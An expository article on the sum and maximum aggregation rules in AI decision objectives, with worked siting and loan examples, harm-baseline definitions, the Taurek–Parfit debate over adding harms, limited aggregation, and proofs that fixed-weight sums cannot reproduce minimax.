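# Integrated and peak burden as aggregation rules in AI objectives

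## What do the two rules measure, and when do they disagree?

An objective is the function that a decision-making system is built to minimize or maximize. It scores each available option, and the system selects the option with the best score. If a decision affects only one person, the score can simply measure how that person fares. Decisions about loans, hospital beds or flight paths affect many people whose interests conflict, so an objective for these decisions also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the effects on individuals into one number.

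The two simplest rules are to add up the effects and to consider only the worst one. Both have long been used in moral philosophy, welfare economics and engineering, and applying them to the same facts often leads to different actions.

### From a decision to a single score

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes how such an objective fits into an AI system. A decision, such as a set of loan amounts, gives each stakeholder a utility, which is that person's gain or loss from the decision. A social welfare function combines these utilities into one number, and the system searches for the feasible decision that maximizes this number. In the paper's running example, a bank trains a model to predict each applicant's probability of repaying and defines the applicant's utility as that probability times the amount lent.

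The choice of welfare function can change how a bank divides its loans, even when the predictions and budget stay the same. In an invented example, two applicants each ask for 100, their repayment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the bank has 100 to lend. Lending everything to the first applicant maximizes total utility and gives utilities of 90 and 0. Lending 40 to the first and 60 to the second maximizes the lowest utility and gives each applicant 36.

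Mathematics alone doesn't determine which function to use. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list the maximum, minimum, sum and average as typical aggregation functions, and they argue that choosing one is a normative decision even where designers treat it as a technical detail. Their own formal definition illustrates this. As a minimal condition for combining moral values, they require that adding a morally positive item always raise the result. A sum meets this condition, but a minimum does not, because adding another well-off person leaves the lowest welfare level unchanged. This seemingly technical condition therefore excludes the worst-off rule, at least for comparisons between populations of different sizes.

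A burden, written $b_i$, measures how badly an option affects subject $i$, with higher numbers being worse. A subject is any individual whose burden the objective counts. If the designers leave someone out, harm to that person does not affect the score under either rule, however severe it is.

For $n$ subjects, the integrated burden of an option is the sum

$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i,$$

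and the peak burden is the largest single entry,

$$\max_{i} \, b_i.$$

Under either rule, the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Some models treat the population as continuous, for example residents spread along a river. The integral $\int b(s)\,d\mu(s)$ then replaces the sum, where $\mu$ describes how the population is distributed over the points $s$, and the peak becomes the least upper bound of $b$ over the population. The peak is taken across subjects, not across time. If a person's suffering varies from day to day, $b_i$ already combines it into one figure.

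The total and the average rank options the same way when every option has the same number of subjects, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes the same point about total and average income. If an option changes how many people exist, the total and the average can rank the options differently.

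### One siting decision, three options

Suppose a planning system has to choose a site for a noisy pumping station. It decides once, the burdens are certain, and no later decision will even them out. Two residents, A and B, are the only people affected.

| Option | Burden on A | Burden on B | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

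A system that minimises the sum ranks X and Y equally and chooses either over Z. A system that minimises the maximum chooses Z. Moving from X to Z lowers B's burden by 4 and raises A's by 6. The total rises by 2, so Z is worse than X under the sum. Z is better under the maximum because that rule considers only the highest burden, which falls from 10 to 6.

Each rule discards information. The sum gives (0, 10) and (5, 5) the same score of 10, and the maximum does the same for (0, 10) and (10, 10). *Optimizing Multiple Simultaneous Objectives for Voting and Facility Location* (Han, Jerrett and Anshelevich, 2022) describes this limitation of the maximum in the classic problem of where to build a post office or a supermarket. If the objective is the greatest distance that any client must travel, a site that is far from one client and close to the rest scores no better than a site that is just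 as far from every client.

The disagreement is starker when the options affect very different numbers of people. Suppose one option places a burden of 10 on one person and another places a burden of 0.02 on each of 1,000 people. The totals are 10 and 20, so the sum rule favours burdening the one person. The peaks are 10 and 0.02, so the maximum rule favours spreading the burden over the thousand. With 500 people the sum rule would be indifferent, and with fewer it would agree with the maximum rule. The maximum rule gives the same answer for a thousand people or a billion, as long as each of them bears less than 10. These calculations don't settle the old moral dispute over whether many small harms can outweigh one large harm.

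The size of the population also limits how much the rules can disagree. If no burden is negative, the peak is at most the sum, and the sum is at most $n$ times the peak. The option with the smallest sum therefore has a peak at most $n$ times the lowest peak available. With two subjects, the limit is a factor of 2, and the siting example reaches 10/6, or about 1.7. The example with a thousand people reaches a factor of 500.

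The limit can be much tighter when burdens are distances to a single facility. For this case, Han and colleagues prove that minimising the total distance never makes the greatest distance more than three times its lowest possible value. They also prove that there is always a site where the total and the greatest distance are both within a factor of $1+\sqrt{2}$, about 2.4, of their lowest possible values. The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which implies that people who live close together have similar distances to any third place. Burdens such as pollution and wrongful loan refusals do not satisfy this inequality, so a designer working with them cannot count on the two rules giving similar results.

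### Names in the literature

"Integrated burden" and "peak burden" are descriptive labels, and the rules have other names in the literature. The integrated burden rule is known as the utilitarian rule, the sum rule or, in work on siting, the minisum objective. The peak burden rule is known as minimax when the numbers are costs, maximin when they are welfare levels, and also as the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule.

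An algorithm that minimises the largest loss in a dataset is "Rawlsian" only loosely, because it shares the form of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle but little of its content. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) presents maximin as a criterion based on that principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only so far as they improve the position of the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Rawls applied the principle to "primary goods", all-purpose means such as rights and income, and not to welfare. It adds that he endorsed leximin, a version that breaks ties between the worst-off by comparing the second worst-off.

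In decision theory, "maximin" also refers to a rule under which a single agent who does not know the probabilities chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The minimum in that rule is taken over states of the world, while in the siting example it is taken over people and nothing is uncertain.

### What "ethically weighted" adds

Some objectives multiply each burden by a weight for its moral importance before aggregating. A designer might give extra weight to children, or less weight to an animal than to a human. The scores then become $\sum_i w_i b_i$ or $\max_i w_i b_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are not negative.

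Weighting and aggregation are separate choices, as the siting example shows. If B has a weight of 1.5 and A has a weight of 1, the weighted burdens are (0, 15) for X, (10, 0) for Y and (6, 9) for Z. The sums are 15, 10 and 15, so the sum now selects Y. The maxima are 15, 10 and 9, so the maximum still selects Z. The weight broke the sum's tie between X and Y, but the two rules still disagree. Calling an objective "ethically weighted" therefore doesn't specify which rule it uses. This example doesn't settle whether other weights could make a sum behave like a maximum.

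### Worse than what?

A burden of 6 means six units worse than some reference point, and the table above leaves that point unstated. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, make it explicit. They give each person a default utility $d$, a level that the person can reasonably expect. If an act leads to an outcome with utility $u$, and another available act would have led to utility $u'$, the harm is

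$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d, u') - u\bigr),$$

taken for whichever alternative makes it largest, and it counts only if the act caused the outcome. The harm is thus the shortfall from the default, or from the best that another act could have achieved if that is lower, and it is never negative.

Their restaurant example illustrates both parts. Alice's bill is $100, the customary tip is 20 per cent, and she has only $5 in cash. If she leaves the $5, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, she harms him by $4. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would be harmless, although $30 would be better for him, so minimising harm and maximising welfare are different goals even when only one person is affected.

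The choice of default can change which option is less harmful. In another of their examples, a patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable at utility 0.5, or have surgery that restores her to utility 1 but has a small probability $p$ of killing her (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of $p$, so surgery is less harmful. If she has lived with the medicine for years and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of $0.5p$, so the medicine is less harmful.

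A default can also be an action instead of a level. In an earlier proposal, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare each treatment with doing nothing. Suppose a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent either way. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10 per cent, since half of those it kills would have recovered anyway. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, take being cured as the default, and find that the first harms 16 per cent and the second 20 per cent. They object that with no treatment as the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. That objection seems right, and it applies to any AI system whose designers use inaction as the baseline.

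Their result for several people also depends on their choice of default. Suppose five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. With everyone's current state of health as the default, they conclude, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one, so even a plain sum of harms protects him. This holds only if the patients' default is the course their illness is already taking. If the patients' default is survival, the formula counts five deaths as harms of leaving Billy alone and one death as a harm of taking his organs, so the sum favors killing him.

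The siting example is just as sensitive to the default. Suppose B already lives beside a motorway and the designers lower B's default by 5 for that reason. The burdens become (0, 5) for X, (10, 0) for Y and (6, 1) for Z, and both rules now select X, the site that is worst for B. If the objective counted B's gain under Y as a burden of −5, the sum would still rank X and Y equal, so the sum's ranking depends on B's default because burdens are floored at zero. The maximum shifts to X with or without the floor. Because burdens are measured from defaults, minimising the peak burden amounts to maximin in welfare only when the designers measure everyone's burden from the same welfare level. Otherwise the rule protects whoever loses most, who may be far better off than everyone else.

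Beckers and colleagues name two worries about adding up people's harm scores. One is that a sum treats one person's harm of 1 as identical to another's. The other concerns who bears the harm. For example, two policies might each do 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the 1,000 are picked by chance, and under the other they all belong to the same poor minority. The sum is 1,000 and the maximum is 1 under both policies, so neither rule distinguishes between them.

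Their remedy, which they only sketch, keeps the sum and adds a penalty $\alpha$ whenever some group's average harm exceeds the population's by a margin $\beta$. The designers must list the groups in advance, and a group may be a single person. If they list A and B as groups of one in the original siting example, X and Y each leave one resident with harm 5 units above the average, while Z leaves nobody above it. Z is then chosen for any margin below 5 and any penalty above 2. If every option harms some listed group disproportionately, they all receive the same penalty and the plain sum again decides between them.

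## Can many small harms outweigh one large harm?

Adding up burdens means treating harms to different people as parts of one quantity, so that enough burdens of 0.02 exceed a burden of 10. Philosophers have disputed this since the 1970s. Some deny that harms to separate people ever add up, others think they always do, and many now hold that only fairly serious harms can together outweigh a grave one.

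### The case against adding

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek rejects the common view that the owner ought to save the five. If he had no special concern for any of the six, he would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance of living, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

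Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he would wrong nobody by taking it himself, because none of the five has a claim on it. He infers that another owner may give it to David too. Taurek also rejects the usual reason for saving the five, that five deaths are worse than one. He asks for whom they are worse. Each death is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for any of them.

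Rejecting the sum does not commit Taurek to the peak burden rule, which needs the further premise that the person who would suffer most has priority. He says he is not arguing for sparing one person's pain because it is greater than anyone else's, and he even thinks it permissible to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. In the drug case, the peak rule gives no guidance, since somebody dies either way. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person in each outcome, who lives if the five are saved and dies if they are not. It therefore favours saving the larger group without adding up harms.

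Taurek concedes in a footnote that his position has a problem when the groups overlap. Suppose a rescuer can save A alone, A and B together, or C alone. If saving C is exactly as good as saving A, and exactly as good as saving both A and B, then saving A must be as good as saving both. But saving both is better for B and worse for nobody. Taurek can reply that he doesn't rank these outcomes at all, even as equal, but he would still need to explain how to choose among the three. *Don't Count on Taurek* develops a related objection, that his view leads to inconsistent choices.

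Taurek's claim is also narrower than is often assumed. He accepts that a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail towards the larger of two groups stranded by a volcanic eruption, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. If they bought it without knowing where they would be during an eruption, each would have agreed to a policy of saving the most people, because it maximised their own chance of rescue. (The economist John Harsanyi used a related argument to defend the sum.) The justification fails if most islanders live in the north and everyone knows it, because the policy then gives southerners a lower chance of rescue for the same contribution. Hospitals and city governments are more like the captain than like the private owner of a drug.

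T. M. Scanlon gives a different reason for not adding. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. He counts only objections that individuals have on their own behalf, so a crowd has no objection beyond those of its members. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes the case Scanlon uses to support this. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should not wait, however many people are watching.

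If we add up the harms, the answer depends on the number of viewers. If Jones's extra suffering were two million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, rescuing him at once would cause less total harm than making him wait with one million viewers, but more with five million. Under Scanlon's test, we compare Jones's objection with that of one viewer at a time, so the number of viewers makes no difference.

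Scanlon can still justify saving five people instead of one under this test, using an argument adapted from Frances Kamm. With one person on each side, the claims balance. If adding a second person to one side didn't affect the decision, that person could reasonably object that their life had made no difference. The extra claim therefore breaks the tie.

Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word "speciesism", came closest to adopting the peak rule as a general ethic. His "painism" covers every being that can feel pain. Ryder refuses to add pains across individuals because nobody experiences the total. He gives priority to whoever suffers most. On a strict reading, sparing one animal a pain of 10 matters more than sparing a million animals a pain of 9.9 each. Few people who find the transmitter-room verdict obvious would accept this conclusion.

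### The case for adding

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies to Taurek, first disputing the step from what David may do to what everyone else may do. Most people think a person may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life because the arm is his own. That permission does not extend to a third party who would lose nothing either way.

Parfit then questions Taurek's view that a total of pain is unintelligible. A person can judge that fifty minor headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine because they would involve more suffering. If fifty people each have one such headache, the total suffering is about the same, in the same sense of "total". Parfit quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that no one suffers the combined pain of two people with toothache. Parfit accepts this but denies that pain must all be felt by one person to add up to more pain. By the same reasoning, it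 would all have to be felt at one moment, so a long illness would contain no more suffering than its worst instant.

Someone might grant that a total makes sense, and that there is more pain when more people suffer, but deny that this is morally worse. Parfit imagines a person who would spare Z a day of agony rather than spare any number of others a day of minor pain, and asks how that person could defend the choice. The person might say that Z would be the worst off, and that the worst-off have priority. Parfit rules this out by supposing that each of the others was in agony the day before, while Z had only minor pain, so that over the two days Z would suffer no more than they did. The person might say instead that agony is infinitely worse than minor pain, but Z would prefer one day of agony to a thousand days of minor pain, so the difference is finite. The person could also reply that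 minor pains are too slight to matter morally, but then the case can be restated with slightly worse pains. Two answers remain. Taurek's is that pains in different lives cannot be morally summed. The other is that the urgency of a person's claim does not always match the badness of the outcome, so it can be right to help Z even though the result is worse overall.

Parfit rejects Taurek's proposal to flip a coin between saving the larger group and the smaller one. He argues that saving the larger group already gives equal weight to everyone: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, also rejects Taurek's claim that the moral question concerns only the losses individuals suffer. Sanders thinks the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

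In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad the results are, cannot hold that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He builds a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of some lesser injury, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles down to mild headaches. If every link holds, and if "better than" is transitive (whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z), then one death is better than some finite number of mild headaches.

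To break the chain, a critic has to find one harm so bad that no number of slightly smaller harms outweighs it. Norcross considers death the most likely candidate. But he points out that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

He supports the links with a general claim that for every misfortune short of the worst possible one, there is a worse misfortune that enough cases of the lesser one can outweigh. That claim alone does not show that the chain reaches death. If ordinary injuries had severities of 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, enough cases of each would outweigh one case of the next, but no number of any of them would outweigh a harm of infinite severity. The argument therefore also assumes that enough mutilations can outweigh one death, and that there is no similar gap lower in the chain. Both assumptions are plausible, but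 a critic can deny either without absurdity.

Norcross's other argument concerns risks that societies already accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, and the benefit of higher limits is mostly convenience, yet hardly anyone thinks the United States is obliged to impose the lower limit. Norcross therefore challenges anyone who rejects trading a life for relief from headaches to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and he considers eight. One is that nobody can identify the victims of fast traffic in advance. Norcross replies that a governor who bombs a city without knowing who is still alive there is no better than one who first records the survivors' names. Another is that the victims may have accepted the risk, but many are children, and others never go near a car and die from the extra pollution. A third is that letting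 people die may be less bad than killing them. Norcross answers with the case of a man who passes a drowning baby while hurrying to deliver a headache cure. Leaving her to drown seems as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches.

The traffic example is weaker than he needs because slower traffic does serious harm to some people as well as slight harm to many. Roads carry ambulances, food and people on their way to work. Someone who refuses to add small harms could therefore accept fast roads to prevent the serious ones. This reply is convincing against very low speed limits, but it is harder to believe that serious harm to anyone justifies a limit of 60 miles per hour rather than 50.

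*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) argues from two premises that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. The first premise is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which can be expected to kill five of them. The second is that it is better for the five million to run that risk than to have the headaches, which fits how readily people take small risks for small comforts. A defender of the peak rule will deny the first premise because none of the five million faces anything close to certain death, at least if a burden is measured before chance has decided who dies. The defender must then accept a policy that can be expected to kill five people in order to save one.

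### Who is worst off, and who loses most?

"Protect the person with the most at stake" can mean keeping the highest burden as low as possible, which is the peak burden rule, or keeping the largest complaint as low as possible. A person's complaint against an option is the extra burden they would bear under it compared with the alternative. Suppose a system must choose between options P and Q for two people.

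| Option | Burden on A | Burden on B | A's complaint | B's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The peak burden is 9 under P and 8 under Q, so the peak rule picks Q. A's complaint against P is only 1, since A would have a burden of 8 under Q. B's complaint against Q is 5, so the complaint rule picks P.

Here the sum also picks P, with a total of 10 against 14 for Q. Whenever one person gains and one loses, the sum and the complaint rule pick the same option, because the larger change decides both. They can differ when more people are affected. With ten people in A's position and one in B's, the totals become 91 for P and 86 for Q, so the sum switches to Q. The complaint rule still picks P, since no individual complaint has changed.

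One of Parfit's cases tests which of the two ideas a person actually holds. A doctor can save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save many blind people from getting arthritis. Suppose arthritis is a burden of 3, blindness 7, and both together 10. The person with arthritis has the largest complaint, 7 against 3 for each of the others, so the complaint rule favours saving that person's sight. But someone ends up both blind and arthritic whatever the doctor does, so the peak is 10 either way. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the blind group, because helping them leaves only one person with both conditions. Parfit suspects that many people who claim to favour the greatest individual loss would hesitate here, because their real concern is who ends up worst off.

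Opponents of adding harms across people differ in what they compare. Taurek compares what each person stands to lose, Ryder is concerned with how much each person suffers, and Scanlon allows an objection to draw on both. In AI objectives, the definition of burden often hides this distinction. If the default in Beckers and colleagues' harm formula is so high that it never takes effect, the formula measures exactly the shortfall from an available alternative, so minimising the largest harm means minimising the largest complaint.

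The complaint rule can rank outcomes in a cycle, a defect that the peak rule lacks. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares two outcomes that give utilities (here, higher is better) of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) to Tom, Dick and Harriet. An impartial observer should find them equally good, since they contain the same three levels in a different order. Yet the complaint rule ranks the second higher, because Tom would lose 2 under the first, while Dick and Harriet would each lose 1 under the second. By the same reasoning, a third outcome, (2, 3, 1), beats (3, 1, 2), because Dick gains 2 and the others lose 1 each. But (1, 2, 3) beats (2, 3, 1), because Harriet gains 2 and the others lose 1 each, which completes the cycle. The sum, the peak rule and leximin all rank the three outcomes equally.

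### Limited aggregation

Many people want to interrupt the match for Jones and also to save a million people from paralysis even if one other person dies as a result. Limited aggregation is an attempt to justify both. Kamm had earlier argued that some benefits are irrelevant to some choices. For example, a rescuer deciding which of two people to save from death should not be swayed because one option would also cure a third person's sore throat. The most influential version of limited aggregation is Alex Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims, from 2014. On this view, a person's claim is what they stand to lose if the choice goes against them, and claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

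In an illustrative case, a death has a weight of 1,000, a broken leg 100 and a headache 10, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. Enough broken legs can then outweigh a death, and enough headaches can outweigh a broken leg, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death, because 10 is less than a tenth of 1,000.

The view's main weakness is that it can rank options in a cycle. Norcross describes a runaway trolley that can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches. On the weights above, killing one person is better than breaking the legs, which total 100 million, and breaking the legs is better than causing the headaches, which total 100 billion. Yet causing the headaches is better than killing one person, because headaches do not count when weighed against a death. Norcross uses this cycle to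 show what follows if "better than" is not transitive. *Partial aggregation in ethics* (Horton, 2021) discusses such cycles and the related problem that options nobody chooses can change what a person should do.

The second problem appears when all three options are available at once. If the strongest claim in the whole case sets the standard, the possible death disqualifies the headaches from counting, so the driver should cause them. If the track leading to the single victim is then closed, the headaches count again, and ten billion of them outweigh a million broken legs, so the driver should break the legs. Removing an option he had already rejected reverses his choice between the other two. An automated planner using this rule could change its decision merely because its search found another bad option.

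Voorhoeve accepts this dependence. He holds that a claim's relevance depends on how it compares with what others stand to lose, so the answer can properly change when those potential losses change. This reply is reasonable if the theory concerns what people may justifiably do to one another, but much less convincing if it is supposed to rank outcomes from better to worse. Horton's survey distinguishes these two versions of limited aggregation and finds difficulties in both.

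Horton also uses risk to argue against limited aggregation. Suppose it is right to spare someone a headache by exposing that person to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the same choice is made for five million people, with independent risks, the chance that at least one of them dies is more than 99 per cent. Yet the series prevents only headaches, and under limited aggregation preventing headaches cannot justify a death. Horton concludes that only full aggregation is defensible. A defender of limited aggregation can refuse to treat the series as one act, or can assess each person's claim by the risk they face beforehand. The first reply makes the verdict depend on how the choices are grouped, and the second makes it depend on when the burdens are measured.

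Patrick Tomlin's objection concerns which claim sets the standard of relevance. Suppose one side has ten billion people with headaches and the other has a million people with broken legs. The headaches outweigh the broken legs. Now add one person facing death to the headache side. If the strongest claim in the whole case sets the standard, the headaches no longer count and the million broken legs outweigh the single death, so adding a claim to the winning side has made it lose. Measuring each claim against the strongest claim on the *opposite* side avoids this, because the headaches are then compared with broken legs and still count. But a headache on the broken-leg side would be compared with the death and would not count, even though it hurts just as much as a headache on the other side.

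One response is to make relevance local. A headache on either side can count against opposing headaches and broken legs, but never against a death. Van Gils examines this approach in a doctoral thesis and finds ambiguities in how to match opposing claims and how to treat a claim that is only partly offset. For instance, if five broken legs offset half of a death claim, the remaining half could still count as a death, which headaches cannot count against, or as a lesser claim that they can outweigh. Local relevance removes the unequal treatment of equal headaches, but a programmer could not implement it until someone settled these questions.

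*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, an undated manuscript, attacks the middle position from the opposite direction to Horton. It asks how much it matters, in itself, if an unimaginably large audience waits a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting. If the delay matters enormously, then small harms add up, and the intuition about Jones is suspect. If it hardly matters, then small harms do not add up even when nothing more serious opposes them. The manuscript concludes that they never add up. It borrows an analogy from a Taurek paper that appeared only in 2021, which says that people differ in sprinting ability, but no number of ordinary runners together has more of it than Usain Bolt. A defender of limited aggregation can use Parfit's distinction between urgent claims and bad outcomes to deny that the delay has any importance apart from the choice at hand.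 This defence works only for the version of limited aggregation that concerns what people may do.

### The two tyrannies

Economists have shown that the difficulty is not limited to one philosopher's formula. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne ask whether a theory can give the worst-off some priority, short of absolute priority, without adding benefits across people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden describe the obstacle in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). They call it the tyranny of aggregation when a rule imposes a large sacrifice on the worst-off person for tiny gains to many well-off people, and the tyranny of non-aggregation when a rule imposes substantial sacrifices on any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to the worst-off.

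As Sakamoto reports the theorem, no transitive ranking of outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

- *Weak Pareto*: a change that lowers everyone's burden is an improvement.
- *Pigou–Dalton transfer*: shifting burden from a worse-off to a better-off person, without changing the total or reversing their positions, does not make things worse.
- *Replication invariance*: if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when the whole population is copied any number of times.
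- *Minimal non-aggregation*: a sufficiently large gain to a very badly off person can justify a sufficiently small loss to each of any number of well-off people.
- *Minimal aggregation*: for at least one population size, a sufficiently small loss to one person does not block large gains to all the others.

Sakamoto proves a related impossibility without assuming Pigou–Dalton transfer or replication invariance. He strengthens the aggregation condition so that a small loss to one person is acceptable whenever some fixed number of others each gain enough, whatever the size of the population. A simplified version of his proof starts with one badly off person with a burden of 200 and 810 well-off people with burdens of 10. Suppose it is acceptable under non-aggregation to relieve the badly off person by 20 at a cost of 1 to each well-off person, and acceptable under aggregation to add 1 to the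 badly off person's burden if ten others are each relieved by 3.

| Stage | Badly off person | Each well-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 10 |
| After 4 steps of relief for the badly off person | 120 | 14 |
| After 81 steps of relief for the well-off, ten at a time | 201 | 11 |

Each of the 85 steps leads to an outcome at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last outcome is at least as good as the first. But all 811 people are worse off in the last outcome than in the first, so this ranking violates weak Pareto.

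Dropping aggregation restores consistency, but Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that the other conditions together force the ranking to follow maximin. The same numbers illustrate why. Copying the population a hundred times gives 100 equally badly off people and 81,000 well-off ones. Non-aggregation, applied to five of the badly off in turn, allows each of them to be relieved by 20 at a total loss of 5 to every well-off person. Pigou–Dalton then permits sharing the relief among all 100, so that each is relieved by 1. By replication invariance, the same trade is acceptable in the original population, where relief of 1 for one person justifies a loss of 5 for each of 810. With a thousand copies, relief of 0.1 is enough. In this way, a condition that only rules out sacrificing one person for trifles leads to absolute priority for the worst-off. Sakamoto adds that a stronger non-aggregation condition,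 which applies at every level of welfare, leads to leximin when combined with replication invariance, equal treatment of persons, and a Pareto condition that also approves changes benefiting only some people.

Norcross and other supporters of the sum reject non-aggregation. In the example, they refuse the first step, which reduces one person's burden by 20 and adds 810 in total to the others' burdens. Supporters of maximin and leximin reject aggregation and refuse the first step that adds to the badly off person's burden. Taurek refuses to rank outcomes from an impersonal point of view, so the theorem does not apply to his view.

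Limited aggregation approves all 85 steps under the one-tenth standard used above, and so does the complaint rule. Defenders of either rule must therefore deny that a series of acceptable steps always adds up to an acceptable change. That position is coherent for someone making a single choice, but a system that applied either rule to these decisions one at a time would leave everyone worse off.

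Fleurbaey and Tungodden keep both principles by giving up replication invariance. Sakamoto does the same, with a version of aggregation that requires a fixed *proportion* of the population to gain. If each of the 81 later steps had to help a tenth of the population, the well-off would each receive several rounds of relief and end up better off than they began, so the contradiction would not arise. But without replication invariance, a policy that is right for one town may be wrong for a country made up of copies of that town.

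## Can a choice of weights make the sum act like the maximum?

A planner may want to protect the worst-off person but have software that only minimises sums. In some problems, giving fixed extra weight to some people's burdens leads to the same choice as minimising the largest burden, but finding those weights amounts to solving the minimax problem itself. No fixed weights make the sum reproduce the maximum's scores, or its ranking of every possible set of burdens.

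### Scores and rankings

Fixed weights are multipliers that the designer attaches to A and B before comparing any options. Suppose that some pair of weights satisfied

$$w_A b_A + w_B b_B = \max(b_A, b_B)$$

for all burdens. The maximum of (1, 0) is 1, so $w_A$ must be 1. The maximum of (0, 1) is also 1, so $w_B$ must be 1 too. But then (1, 1) scores 2, while its maximum is 1. With $n$ people, the same argument forces every weight to be 1, and the sum is then $n$ times too large whenever everyone bears the same burden.

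The sum only has to rank options in the same order as the maximum for the planner to make the same decisions. The scores themselves can differ, since doubling every score, for instance, changes no decision. The designer could also transform the burdens in ways other than multiplying them by weights. Squaring each burden before adding, for example, gives large burdens extra influence. In general, the score could be $f_A(b_A) + f_B(b_B)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are any functions.

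Even this much freedom is not enough. The maximum of (1, 3) equals the maximum of (2, 3), so the sum would have to tie them:

$$f_A(1) + f_B(3) = f_A(2) + f_B(3), \quad\text{hence}\quad f_A(1) = f_A(2).$$

The maximum also ranks (1, 0) above (2, 0), since 1 is a smaller burden than 2. The sum would therefore need

$$f_A(1) + f_B(0) < f_A(2) + f_B(0), \quad\text{hence}\quad f_A(1) < f_A(2),$$

which contradicts the first result. Adding more people with burdens of zero leaves the argument unchanged. Very steep functions, such as high powers, can approximate the maximum, but they cannot reproduce its ties.

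The obstacle is that a sum counts each person's burden separately. Raising A's burden from 1 to 2 adds the same amount to the sum no matter what B bears, but it raises the maximum only if B bears less than 2.

Adaptive weights, which depend on the burdens themselves, avoid the problem. If $\Delta$ stands for all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1, then

$$\max_i b_i = \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_i w_i b_i.$$

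A weighted average can never exceed its largest entry, and putting all the weight on that entry makes the two equal. For (1, 3) all the weight goes to B, and for (2, 0) it goes to A. The maximum is therefore the weighted average we get when an opponent sees the option first and then picks the weights that make it look worst. This is the peak burden rule in other notation, and it leaves open what happens when the weights must be chosen before the option is known.

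### Options that no weights select

In the siting example, X has burdens (0, 10), Y has (10, 0) and Z has (6, 6), and the maximum selects Z. Give A a weight of $w$ and B a weight of $1-w$. Making the weights add up to 1 loses nothing, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the ranking as it was. The scores are

$$X: 10(1-w), \qquad Y: 10w, \qquad Z: 6.$$

The scores of X and Y add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or less. Z always scores 6, so no weights select it.

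No weighted sum selects Z, even though Z is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is available. A Pareto improvement is a change that lowers somebody's burden and raises nobody's, but moving from Z to X would hurt B, and moving to Y would hurt A. In the standard vocabulary, given in the appendix to *ParetoChat* (2026), a Pareto-optimal point is *supported* if some weighted sum selects it and *unsupported*, like Z, if none does.

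A graph with A's burden on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching an option. The line joining X and Y passes through (5, 5), and Z lies beyond it at (6, 6). Any line the planner draws through Z therefore has X or Y on the side nearer the origin. With more than two people, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) states the general result that no weights lead to a point if every hyperplane through it has available options on both sides. The paper traces this result to work by Koski in 1985 and by Das and Dennis in 1997.

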